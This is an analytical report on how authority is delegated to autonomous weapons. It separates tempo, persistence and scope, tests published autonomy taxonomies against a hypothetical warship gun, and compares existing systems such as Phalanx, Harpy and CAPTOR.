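# Tempo, persistence and scope in the authority delegated to military AI

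## What does a commander delegate to a weapon that acts on its own?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has switched it on, can pick out targets and attack them without further human input. The category is older than modern artificial intelligence and includes devices as crude as mines. It also includes the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on US Navy ships. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) notes that the gun shoots at fast incoming objects without a human's permission. More recently, armed forces have wanted such weapons to do a wider range of jobs. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, lists swarms, AI in targeting and a widening of the types of target among the current trends.

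A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon permits it to act at a certain speed, for a certain time, and against certain targets in a certain place. These permissions can vary separately. For example, a commander can allow a weapon to fire within a second and still make it stop after ten minutes. Debate about these weapons nevertheless tends to treat "autonomy" as a single quantity that a weapon has more or less of.

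### From activation to engagement

Activation is the human act after which a system can select and engage targets without further input. As the ICRC describes it, sensors then measure signals such as heat, movement, shape, speed or radar signal, and the system compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of the kind of object it is meant to hit. A match triggers an engagement, which is one application of force to one target. Jamming a drone's radio link, or an equivalent cyber effect, also counts as an engagement here.

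The person who activates an autonomous weapon approves a description of a target but does not choose the particular object the weapon will strike. Anything that fits the description can set it off, including something nobody meant to hit. An ordinary guided missile differs because, although it may steer itself, a human has already picked out the ship it is heading for. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes weapons that only navigate or lock on to a pre-defined target by themselves, as well as software that only advises a human.

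The US military's definition is close to this one. It covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by ..." (quoted in Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). This includes systems with a human supervisor, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). There is little agreement beyond this. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) finds no universally accepted test for a fully autonomous weapon, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) makes the same complaint about Washington.

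### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described by the person's place in a "loop" of detecting, deciding and firing. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) sort existing weapons this way in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

With a human *in* the loop, a person decides on each target or specific group of targets before the weapon engages. A fighter pilot who fires at aircraft beyond visual range is in the loop, even though the pilot never sees them and relies on a computer to interpret the radar data. With a human *on* the loop, the system engages whatever meets its programmed rules while a person watches and can halt it. Ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot air defences can operate under this kind of supervision. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such systems. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can monitor the weapon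 or call it off after activation. Their main example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies a search pattern over a wide area and dives into an enemy radar when it finds one.

Almost all autonomous weapons in use today have a human supervisor in real time, according to the ICRC, with mines as the notorious exception. But Scharre and Horowitz concede that when an engagement takes only seconds, the supervisor may be unable to prevent a wrong shot and can only shut the system down before the next one. Even an operator who must approve a target can add very little to the decision. *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026), written for Small Wars Journal by the retired US Army lieutenant general Eric Wesley and the defence executive Aaron Poynton, describes a hypothetical operator who has been awake for 18 hours and is under fire, with seconds to confirm a target that the machine has already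 classified.

A weapon can also change category in mid-flight, so the loop labels fit a mode of operation better than a machine. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes systems that become autonomous only if they lose contact with their operators.

They also omit a good deal. A supervised gun is "on the loop" whether a captain switches it on for ten minutes or leaves it running for a month, and whether it may fire only at missiles or at anything approaching. These cases differ in the terms on which the human handed over the authority.

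### The terms of a grant

A grant of authority is a human decision that permits a system to act within stated limits. Institutions routinely grant authority this way by approving rules instead of individual actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, formally defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of possible actions that pass all four tests for meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional authority. The system acts inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate the matter or abstain beyond it. A second version allows for uncertainty about whether an action passes, and requires more confidence for more severe actions.

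In the Small Wars Journal article's military example, a commander authorises a system to operate for one hour, within fixed geographical boundaries, against enemy armoured vehicles. The commander also sets confidence thresholds and abort procedures. The limits on time, area and targets are of different kinds, and the example does not specify how quickly the system may shoot. This report uses the terms tempo, persistence and scope to distinguish such limits.

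**Tempo** is how quickly a system acts, measured by its reaction time, in seconds from detection to action, and its rate, in engagements per minute. A weapon can be fast by one measure and slow by the other. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* dates the start of automation in weapons to the Gatling gun of the American Civil War, citing its 300 rounds a minute against a rifled musket's three. But the gun's reaction time was that of the soldier at the crank. A mine reacts almost at once but acts only once. Rate is better counted in engagements than in rounds, because a burst of a hundred rounds at one missile is a single engagement.

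**Persistence** is how long a system may go on acting before a human must approve again, measured in minutes, hours or days. The fresh approval that extends a grant is a renewal. Persistence differs from endurance, which is how long the machine can physically keep running. WJLTA's *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021) reports that the Harpy has an endurance of up to two and a half hours of loitering. A ship's gun can stay powered for weeks on a grant that lapses after twenty minutes. Persistence and endurance are equal only when nobody can reach the weapon after launch and it has no timer to stop it early, because then the authority lasts as long as the fuel. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes more generally between what a system is permitted to do and what it can cause, and adds that written limits work only if procedures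 and technical controls enforce them. A twenty-minute limit in a captain's orders therefore needs a timer in the gun, or a person who will certainly switch the gun off.

Supervision does not shorten persistence, because a supervised weapon keeps operating until someone stops it. If the officer at the console falls asleep, a supervised gun goes on firing, whereas a gun that needs a human to renew its authority stops firing when the current grant runs out.

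**Scope** is the breadth of what the grant permits. It has no single unit, because it has four parts:

- *Types of target*, which a commander can list: missiles, radars, tanks, people.
- *Area*, in square kilometres, or in degrees of arc and range. *Stop Saying "AI"* contrasts "last mile" autonomy, which takes over only for the end of an attack, with weapons that search vast areas for something to hit.
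- *Kinds of action*. The US Marine Corps's MADIS air-defence system, to take a case from Defense One, can jam a drone, launch a Stinger missile at it or fire a 30 mm cannon, and a grant might cover the jammer alone.
- *Goals*. Armies already give human subordinates a "commander's intent", which Hepworth and colleagues explain as a concise statement of purpose, method and end state, and leave them to work out the actions. "Shoot down missiles heading for this ship" is a narrow goal. "Keep the strait open" is a very broad one.

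The goal is hard to separate from the rest of the scope, because a system with a broad enough goal has to choose its own targets, places and methods. A commander who widens the goal may therefore widen the rest of the scope without saying so. One grant of authority is clearly broader than another only when it permits everything the other permits and something more. There is no neutral way to say whether a grant against missiles over a hundred square kilometres is broader than a grant against boats over one square kilometre.

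The division into tempo, persistence and scope is an analytical tool that combines parts of several published schemes, not an official standard. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on the subject, refers to the timeframe and geographical area that a commander intends, and the concept of target profiles comes from the ICRC.

### One gun, four grants

Suppose a warship's captain expects a missile attack from the north. The captain authorises the ship's defensive gun to fire for twenty minutes, within a 60-degree sector, at incoming missiles only. After detecting a missile, the gun must wait five seconds before firing so that an officer can veto the shot, and it may engage at most four times a minute. (The numbers are invented.) The captain could loosen this authority in three ways, each changing one term.

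| Grant | Tempo | Persistence | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Five-second hold; four engagements a minute | 20 minutes | Incoming missiles, 60-degree sector |
| Faster | No hold; four engagements a minute | 20 minutes | Incoming missiles, 60-degree sector |
| Longer | Five-second hold; four engagements a minute | 12 hours | Incoming missiles, 60-degree sector |
| Broader | Five-second hold; four engagements a minute | 20 minutes | Missiles, aircraft and small boats, 60-degree sector |

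Under the faster grant, the officer no longer has five seconds to notice that something is wrong with a particular shot. The weapon can still fire only during the same twenty minutes, in the same sector, and at something that resembles a missile in flight, so any mistake falls within those limits.

Under the longer grant, the officer still has five seconds, but the captain no longer reassesses the surroundings every twenty minutes. Over twelve hours, the original terms would have required one activation and 35 renewals, each an occasion to ask whether a friendly helicopter was due back or whether the attack was still likely. With the longer grant, the captain answers those questions only once, so in the last hour the gun is acting on a judgement that is more than eleven hours old.

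Under the broader grant, the target may have people inside it. Lawyers call a missile a military objective by nature, meaning that it is inherently military, and the ICRC notes that present-day autonomous weapons generally attack only objects of this kind. A small boat heading fast for a warship may be carrying an attacker, a smuggler or a fisherman who has not understood the warning. The captain's approval is as recent as before and the officer has as long to intervene, but the officer's decision is much harder.

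A newspaper could fairly report any of the three changes as "more autonomy for the gun".

### The claim that a fast enemy compels delegation

Many soldiers and officials argue that they no longer really have a choice. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the head of US Army Space and Missile Defense Command, said that future defences against drones and missiles should identify a threat and then select the right interceptor automatically. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said, according to Defense One. He expected swarms of enemy drones to grow large enough to overwhelm current defences.

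The argument in its strongest form is that a human decision takes some minimum time, which training cannot eliminate. An attacker can use faster weapons, or send so many at once that the defender has less than that minimum for each. A defender who insists on approving every shot will then lose the ship, however good the officer's judgement. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* warns that, for a specific class of decisions, an attacker that has also removed its own human checks can observe and act at machine speed while the defender does so at human speed. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* says operators should have time to evaluate a machine's recommendations, but warns that even a five-second minimum for human decisions would be a disadvantage against an enemy without one.

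Some people who want firm human control accept part of this. In July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a bipartisan bill that would keep every use of autonomous force under human command responsibility. But the bill exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept incoming weapons, as the Small Wars Journal article points out.

A lack of time to approve each shot does not by itself show that a weapon needs more autonomy in general. Gainey describes a need for a quicker response and a free choice among interceptors. That covers tempo and one part of scope, the kinds of action, but not how long the authority should last. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made a broader case to a Senate panel in May 2026. He said that the US directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can now do. The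 Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War* records two examples he gave: a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a system to seek out mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

The 90 seconds are a real deadline, and in an earlier interview, which SecurityWeek reported, Michael argued that a human operator might not be able to tell the targets apart by eye. A mine in the strait sets no such deadline, so the enemy's speed is not a reason to let a machine hunt for it over a large area for days. There may be other good reasons to do so, starting with the safety of the crew who would otherwise do the hunting.

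The claim under test therefore has three parts. A fast adversary is said to force a defender to let weapons act sooner, to let them act for longer without renewed approval, and to let them act against more things, in more places or toward broader goals. Evidence for one part is not evidence for the others. General Gainey did not think automation was the main answer even to drone swarms, and said it was more important to add sensors, intelligence and people to the defence. A sensor that detects a drone earlier gives a human more time to decide.

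## What do published taxonomies of autonomy separate?

Engineers have graded machines by their autonomy since the 1970s without agreeing on what the grades should measure. Andrew Williams reviewed the main schemes in *Autonomous Systems* (2015), a NATO volume he co-edited with Scharre, and sorted them into three kinds. A linear scale places every machine on a single series of levels. A multi-dimensional scale gives a machine a separate level for each of several functions. A contextual scale rates a machine against external factors, such as the difficulty of its mission. Williams explains that defence officials originally wanted levels so that they could tell whether a technology programme was on course to deliver more autonomy.

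People now use the engineering term "level of autonomy" in arguments about what weapons should be allowed to do, so it matters how much of a commander's grant of authority a level can describe. Nobody designed these schemes for that purpose, but the warship captain's four grants can test them. The original grant required a five-second hold before each shot, lasted 20 minutes and permitted fire only at missiles. The other three were faster, longer or broader.

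### What the levels count

The best-known scale has ten levels and comes from Thomas Sheridan, who published it with William Verplank in 1978. As Williams reprints it, the computer gives no help at level 1, a full set of options at level 2, a shortlist at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always tells the human what it did at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

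Sheridan's ladder describes how a human and a computer share a single decision. The captain's original grant is at level 6 because the officer has five seconds to veto each shot. Removing the hold moves the gun to level 7, provided it still reports what it has done. With the hold in place, the gun stays at level 6 even if the captain extends its authority from 20 minutes to 12 hours and adds aircraft and small boats to its targets. Tempo affects the level only through whether the officer has a veto window. A window of five seconds and one of five minutes are both level 6, and the number of engagements per minute makes no difference.

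Other scales use the same terms to mean different things. In 2004, an industry group advising NATO proposed four levels based on what determines a machine's behaviour: an operator's commands, fixed built-in functions, rules directed at a goal, or rules that the machine can modify by learning. The group placed nearly all the drones of its day at level 1 or 2. A mine would be at the top of Sheridan's scale, because it acts without human input once armed, but only at level 2 of the industry group's.

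Bruce Clough of the US Air Force's research laboratory devised a scale for drones that runs from 0, a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, full autonomy. Some levels require a response in real time, but the levels differ mainly in how well the drones can interpret the battlefield and how broad an assignment they can accept. At level 4 a drone receives a tactical plan. At level 7 a group of drones receives a tactical goal, and at level 8 the group receives a strategic goal and may also choose targets of opportunity. Clough's example of a strategic goal is "go SCUD hunting", an order to find and destroy an enemy's ballistic missiles. A higher level therefore means a broader scope, at least in goals, but the scale doesn't set how long the hunt may last or where it must stop.

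"Level 8 autonomy" might therefore mean a computer that reports its actions only when someone asks, or a flight of drones looking for missiles.

### Separate levels for separate functions

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens revised the approach in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. For example, a radar might sort its contacts without help while a person makes every decision to fire.

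Ryan Proud and colleagues developed a more detailed version for NASA's Johnson Space Center in 2003, which Williams also reprints. It has eight levels for each of four functions: observe, orient, decide and act. Under "act", levels 4 and 5 give the human a limited time to veto, and at level 6 the computer acts first and the human can override it afterwards. The captain's faster grant therefore moves the gun from level 4 to level 6 under "act". The longer and broader grants do not change its level for any function. The scale allows 8⁴, or 4,096, different profiles, but a grant of 20 minutes and an otherwise identical grant of 12 hours have the same profile.

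In 2012 a Pentagon task force rejected the use of levels of autonomy. According to Williams, it concluded that levels focused designers on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and that a system could be at more than one level at once. The task force wanted designers to record how the division of work between human and computer changes between mission phases. That would add time to the description, but only as a sequence of phases. An order can specify who does what in each phase without setting when the authority ends.

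### Rating the mission and its surroundings

The *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007), which a working group of engineers and military users drew up under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rates a machine on three axes: its independence from humans, the complexity of its mission and the complexity of its environment. Each axis combines the scores from several metrics. The framework uses a washing machine to show why independence alone is not enough, since it needs no human help during a cycle, yet few people would call it highly autonomous.

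The metric nearest to persistence is the share of mission time during which humans intervene, but it does not measure how long the machine runs between interventions. If an operator attends to a machine for six minutes in an hour, the share is 10 per cent. It is the same whether the operator spends all six minutes at the start and then leaves the machine alone for 54 minutes, or checks it for six seconds in every minute and never leaves it alone for more than 54 seconds.

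The taxonomies cover goals much better. NIST ranks the kinds of instruction a human can give, from direct control of the machine's moving parts, through a route and a list of tasks, to tactical goals, strategic goals and a whole mission. This ranking is close to a scale of how broad a goal is.

The other terms of a grant appear among the things that make a mission or an environment difficult. Mission complexity takes in deadlines and rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and against whom a force may fire. Environmental complexity takes in changes in operational tempo and the rate at which obstacles turn up. Area enters in a more roundabout way. The working group proposed to measure environmental complexity by a "solution ratio":

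complexity = number of possible choices ÷ number of choices that meet the objective

A robot in a large, flat, harmless field can go anywhere, so every move is correct and the ratio of possible moves to correct ones is 1, the lowest value for a robot that has any choices. The ratio rises in a cluttered alley, where most moves are wrong, and is infinite if no move works. A huge area can therefore score as less complex than a tiny one. This makes sense for an engineer who wants to know whether a robot will get stuck, but the ratio doesn't measure how much ground a weapon may search, which a lawyer may want to know.

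### Scharre and Horowitz's three axes

Scharre and Horowitz also have three axes: the relationship between human and machine (in, on or out of the loop), the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it makes. They argue that the three vary independently. These axes are different from tempo, persistence and scope.

Machine complexity ranges from "automatic" devices such as tripwires and toasters, through rule-based "automated" ones, to machines whose behaviour nobody could predict by reading their code. It does not correspond to any of the terms of a grant of authority, because a commander can give a simple machine and a sophisticated one the same authority. Scharre and Horowitz similarly say that greater intelligence does not in itself transfer more tasks to the machine.

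The human-machine relationship overlaps with both tempo and persistence. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, describes a semi-autonomous machine as one that performs a function "for some period of time, then stop[s] and wait[s] for human input". This describes persistence without naming it, since the period is how long the grant of authority lasts and the human input renews it. But Scharre doesn't specify how long the period is and uses the stop only to classify the machine as "in the loop", so a machine that stops every ten seconds and one that stops every ten days are both semi-autonomous. If the machine has to wait before each shot, the wait also limits its tempo.

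The type of decision overlaps with scope because it covers the kinds of action a machine performs and, to some extent, the machine's goals. In Scharre's example, a self-driving car handles the driving while a person still picks the destination. The type of decision does not cover the range of things the machine may act against. A gun that detects, selects, aims and fires at missiles performs the same functions when it is also allowed to fire at boats.

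The captain's four grants therefore have the same position on all three axes. In each case, an officer watches the gun and can stop it, and the gun is equally complex and makes the same types of decision.

That does not make the axes wrong. Scharre wanted to show that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term, and argued that even a machine out of contact with its operators works within parameters that humans have set. Tempo, persistence and scope describe those parameters. Williams has a similar aim when he recommends replacing "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions". In one of his model sentences, designers have made a reconnaissance plane's flight, target selection and data processing autonomous. A reader learns which jobs the machine does, but not for how long or over what area.

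### From describing the machine to limiting its use

Taxonomies list time and area separately when they classify what the user must control rather than what the machine can do. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) identify three groups of controls that can compensate for the user's uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will hit, when and where.

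Controls on the weapon's parameters include fail-safe devices and limits on its types of target, where and how long it operates, and its effects. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon, for instance with an exclusion zone at sea or barriers and warning signs on land. Controls through human-machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and intervene.

This scheme distinguishes all four of the captain's grants. The longer grant relaxes the limit on time, and the broader grant relaxes the limit on targets. The faster grant weakens supervision, which, as Boulanin and colleagues say, requires time to intervene. But the scheme has no separate control on how quickly the weapon reacts or how many engagements it may carry out per minute.

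Boulanin and colleagues include the older kind of ladder, which was the whole of Sheridan's scheme, as one part of the third group of controls. They borrow a four-step classification in which the human deliberates about every target, chooses from the weapon's list, approves the weapon's choice, or only keeps a veto. They warn that at the middle two steps, if the person only rubber-stamps what the machine has calculated, the weapon is effectively autonomous, however it is classified.

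Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no single definition will suit every purpose, and that the usual one is so broad that it could cover both a missile-armed drone and a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They propose a short base definition to which a user adds modules. The modules include the level of autonomy, the functions it applies to, whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal, and whether it attacks people or objects. Others cover mobility, swarming, and electronic or cyber attack. No module covers speed, duration or permitted area, although Lundgren and Wood say their list is incomplete.

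Someone could write the missing modules, and the captain's original grant would then define a weapon system that can identify, select and engage missiles without human input at the time, for at most 20 minutes and within a 60-degree sector. But the definition would change whenever the captain changed the order. Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that depend on the purpose of a deployment. They argue that an armed drone remains an autonomous weapon even if its commander has sent it out only to observe. By the same reasoning, a 20-minute limit in the captain's orders describes the grant rather than the weapon, although a timer built into a gun by its manufacturer could form part of the gun's definition.

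### The schemes compared

In the table, "explicit" means a scheme lists the item as something to set or measure. "Implied" means one of the scheme's levels, metrics or rules depends on the item, but the scheme doesn't list it separately. "Absent" covers everything else, including items mentioned only as a reason for using autonomy.

| Scheme | Tempo | Persistence | Target types | Area | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
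| Sheridan's ten levels | Implied (veto time) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Stage models (Parasuraman and colleagues; Proud and colleagues) | Implied (veto time) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Clough's drone levels | Implied (real-time response) | Absent | Implied (targets of opportunity) | Implied (extent of awareness) | Explicit |
| NIST | Implied (deadlines, rate of events) | Implied (share of mission time) | Implied (rules of engagement) | Implied (operating area) | Explicit |
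| Scharre and Horowitz | Absent | Implied (stop and wait) | Absent | Absent | Implied (who picks the destination) |
| Williams, in Williams and Scharre | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Implied (instructions from operators) |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Implied (time to intervene) | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Implied (the task) |
| Lundgren and Wood | Absent | Absent | Explicit | Implied (mobility) | Implied (task set by a human) |

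The markings involve some judgement, particularly in the NIST row, because NIST's metrics touch on almost everything. But a single level clearly hides differences in duration and area. Sheridan's ladder covers neither, and Clough's does not cover duration. Using several dimensions helps little if none of them covers duration or area. Parasuraman's four stages divide up the work of making a decision, whereas a limit on time or area applies to the whole run of decisions.

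Of these schemes, only the SIPRI and ICRC study explicitly includes duration and area. This is probably because most of the others describe either a machine or the moment it makes a choice. How long a weapon may keep making choices, and over what area, usually depends on the order to deploy it.

### Speed as a reason for autonomy

Tempo is not explicit in any of the eight rows. Where speed comes up, it is usually as an argument for autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz explain supervised air defences by the fact that engagements are too short for a human to respond. Williams lists faster execution of tasks first among the benefits of autonomy. In a 2016 study, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, included "rapid decision-making" and "high persistence and endurance" as two items in its list of operational problems that autonomy can ease. The board used "persistence" in the everyday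 military sense of staying on the job, but it did recognise speed and duration as separate needs.

If speed is a reason for autonomy, treating autonomy as a single scale makes a fast threat look like a reason to keep moving up it, with no indication of where to stop. On Sheridan's scale, however, speed is a reason to go only as far as level 7. Moving from level 6 to level 7 removes the wait for a human veto, so the weapon fires sooner. The higher levels don't make it fire any sooner, because levels 8 and 9 differ from 7 only in what the computer tells the human afterwards, and level 10 only in whether it ignores the human altogether.

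Boulanin and colleagues treat speed differently. They accept that some situations, such as a ship defending itself against a large number of missiles, require a weapon to identify and attack targets at machine speed, and that a human supervisor will then be of limited use. To compensate, they recommend tighter controls on the weapon's parameters and environment. In the terms used here, a grant with a higher tempo should come with a shorter duration or a narrower scope. This advice makes sense only if tempo, duration and scope can vary separately and in opposite directions.

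### The case for a single scale

Single scales have survived much criticism because they are useful. Williams says they give policymakers a reasonable grasp of autonomy and are easy to write into policy and legal guidance. The military users who worked with NIST asked for two tools, a detailed one for engineers and testers and a simple one for stating requirements and explaining them to decision-makers. Contractors on the US Army's Future Combat Systems, then a very large robotics programme, used only five names: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. Five names are also far easier for a minister or general to remember than 4,096 profiles.

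Williams points out two problems with schemes that have several dimensions. A machine's rating depends on how the analyst divides up its functions, and it is unclear what to do when a machine scores high on one dimension and low on another. The second problem also applies to tempo, persistence and scope, since nothing ranks a longer grant of authority against a broader one.

A single scale does not solve the problem either, because it produces a ranking by leaving things out. The levels are only categories, as Williams notes, so level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3, and the gap between neighbouring levels has no fixed size. Nor can anyone compare levels from different scales. NIST's working group considered combining its three axes into one index but thought the result would probably be over-simplified. It also saw a danger in averaging, because a robot with poor perception may be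 unable to carry out a complex mission however well it scores on tactics. In such a case, the group preferred to use the lower score.

Simplicity is also a weaker argument for levels when they describe a grant of authority, because a grant has few terms and most are stated in ordinary units. "Twenty minutes, this sector, missiles only" is about as easy to say as "level 6", and an officer can check whether the gun stays within those limits. Levels work best for comparing two modes of the same weapon under the same orders, such as the captain's gun with and without the five-second hold, because everything the scale leaves out is then the same for both.

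A level could also serve as a rough guide across different weapons if the faster ones also tended to run longer and range more widely, but the definitions do not require this.

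## Do existing weapons show the three dimensions varying independently?

Tempo, persistence and scope do vary independently in existing weapons. Some of the fastest autonomous weapons in service can attack only one kind of object, close to the vehicle they protect, and some of the weapons that wait longest for a target are anchored to the seabed. Much of the public evidence comes from *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey for SIPRI. The five weapons described below differ widely, which makes them useful for showing that a combination exists, but they can't show how common it is.

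### Weapons that stop incoming fire

The US Navy first took the Phalanx gun to sea in 1980. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, its search radar picks up an approaching object at about ten nautical miles. The gun's software checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits that the operator can adjust. A second radar locks on at about five miles, and the gun opens fire at about two. It keeps firing until the target disappears from the radar or breaks up, then moves on to the next. The software can handle up to six targets at a time. It does not recognise the radio signals that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves.

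*Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the Navy, describes such weapons as made to respond faster than a human can. Even so, Phalanx does not fire on a target it has detected until the target comes within range. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, the gun ranks its targets at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres a second would take 18 seconds to travel from the first distance to the second, and would hit the ship 12 seconds later.

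The Phalanx fires on its own only if a human has put it in automatic mode. In 1987 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was on standby when Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two Exocet missiles. The gun did not fire, and 37 sailors died. The U.S. Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000) also describes a manual mode, in which the computer recommends firing and the operator fires the gun.

In automatic mode, the MK 15 gun can keep engaging targets until someone changes the mode, although an operator can break off an engagement. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file (2021) lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds and a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles, which is only enough for about 20 seconds of firing. The crew then has to reload, but reloading doesn't renew the gun's authority, because nobody has to reconsider whether it should be active.

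The latest version of Phalanx has an infrared sensor and can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones. An archived U.S. Navy fact file from 2004 describes the gun as automatic against missiles and aircraft but "man-in-the-loop" against small boats, helicopters and other coastal threats. The Navy therefore widened the gun's scope without extending its automatic tempo to the new targets. The land-based version has a narrower scope. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that it can engage only incoming projectiles, mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land.

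Trophy, an Israeli system that protects armoured vehicles from rockets and guided missiles, works in a much smaller space. Like other active protection systems, it detects a projectile, calculates from its speed and path whether it is a threat, and fires a countermeasure to destroy or deflect it. Israeli tanks used Trophy in the 2014 Gaza war. Boulanin and Verbruggen had difficulty finding reaction times for these systems, but they cite a German one that reacts in less than a millisecond. A system that needs 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while a system that needs half a millisecond can stop one launched from ten metres.

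Nobody can approve or veto a shot in that time. The crew can override the system or shut it down if something goes wrong, so they control whether it is running but not how it responds to a particular rocket. On an unmanned vehicle, Trophy reportedly shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator. This limits persistence without reducing tempo, since the system reacts just as quickly while the link lasts.

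### Weapons that search or lie in wait

The Harpy searches for enemy radars in an area that its users choose before launch. It flies there by satellite navigation or along a programmed route, then switches on a seeker that detects radar signals. Harpy-type weapons may also carry rules about which radars to attack first and what to attack if those are absent. Most loitering weapons destroy themselves if they find nothing.

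Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with HARM, an American anti-radar missile. HARM has a range of 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Its users have to fire it at a particular radar because it has no time to search for one. The Harpy can fly 500 km at up to 185 km/h, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, slightly longer than the two and a half hours reported elsewhere. A later model, the Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours.

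All three weapons attack the same kind of target. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor may be no more sophisticated than a guided missile's, and that the main technical differences are flight time and the area covered. Because of those differences, someone who launches a Harpy chooses only a region and a few hours, rather than a particular radar as a pilot firing a HARM does.

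Time and area usually increase together in a flying weapon, because searching more ground takes longer, but not in an encapsulated torpedo mine. The American version, the Mark 60 CAPTOR, was a torpedo in a capsule moored in deep water. When it detected a submarine by sound, the capsule opened and released the torpedo to home in on the submarine. The crew that laid the mine had no further part in the attack. Such a mine can wait for months, but it stays where the crew put it, reaches only as far as its torpedo can run, and can fire only once.

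Scharre and Horowitz consider these mines closer to loitering munitions than to ordinary mines, because the torpedo can pursue its target. The United States has retired its own, but in 2015 Scharre and Horowitz listed a similar weapon, the PMK-2, as in service with Russia and China.

### Guns that watch for people

Boulanin and Verbruggen found only one kind of weapon with software designed to recognize people, the robotic sentry gun. They found three models, two South Korean and one Israeli. The most capable, the Super aEgis II from the South Korean company DODAAM, can reportedly detect a person at up to 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. Sentry guns rely mainly on heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

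DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to do everything itself, including questioning and warning the person it had detected. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company offered three modes, in which a human approves each shot, supervises the gun, or lets it operate alone. According to DODAAM, all its customers had chosen the first mode, in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire.

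In that mode the gun can watch a perimeter for as long as it has power but needs a human for every engagement, so it has great endurance and almost no persistence. The other two models reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes over. Scharre and Horowitz found conflicting accounts of one of them, Samsung's SGR-A1. Some credited it with a supervised autonomous mode, while in others a person had to authorise firing.

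### The five weapons compared

The figures below mostly describe what each machine can do in the mode shown. A commander's grant of authority may be much tighter.

| Weapon and mode | Tempo | Persistence | Target types | Area | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | About 18 seconds from ranking to firing, for a missile at 300 m/s; up to six targets in turn | Until someone changes the mode | Missiles and aircraft | Opens fire within about 3.6 km of the ship | Supervising operator |
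| Trophy | No confirmed figure; under a millisecond for a comparable German system | Until the crew shuts it down or, on an unmanned vehicle, the link fails | Anti-tank rockets and missiles | Immediate surroundings of the vehicle | Crew, or loss of the link |
| Harpy | No confirmed reaction time; one engagement | At least 2.7 hours (nine for the Harpy NG) | Radars | A chosen search area, within a 500 km flight | Impact or end of flight |
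| CAPTOR | No confirmed reaction time; one engagement | Months | Submarines | Fixed position, plus the torpedo's run | Firing its torpedo or running out of power |
| Super aEgis II, as customers use it | Waits for a human before each shot | One engagement | People | Detects up to 3 km by day, 2.2 km at night | Fires only on an operator's command |

These weapons do not fit in a sensible order on a single scale of autonomy. Trophy probably reacts the fastest, but it covers the least ground. CAPTOR can wait hundreds of times longer than a Harpy can fly, but it cannot travel to search for targets. Phalanx and the Super aEgis II watch over similar distances, but Phalanx fires at missiles on its own, while the Super aEgis II needs permission for every shot at a person.

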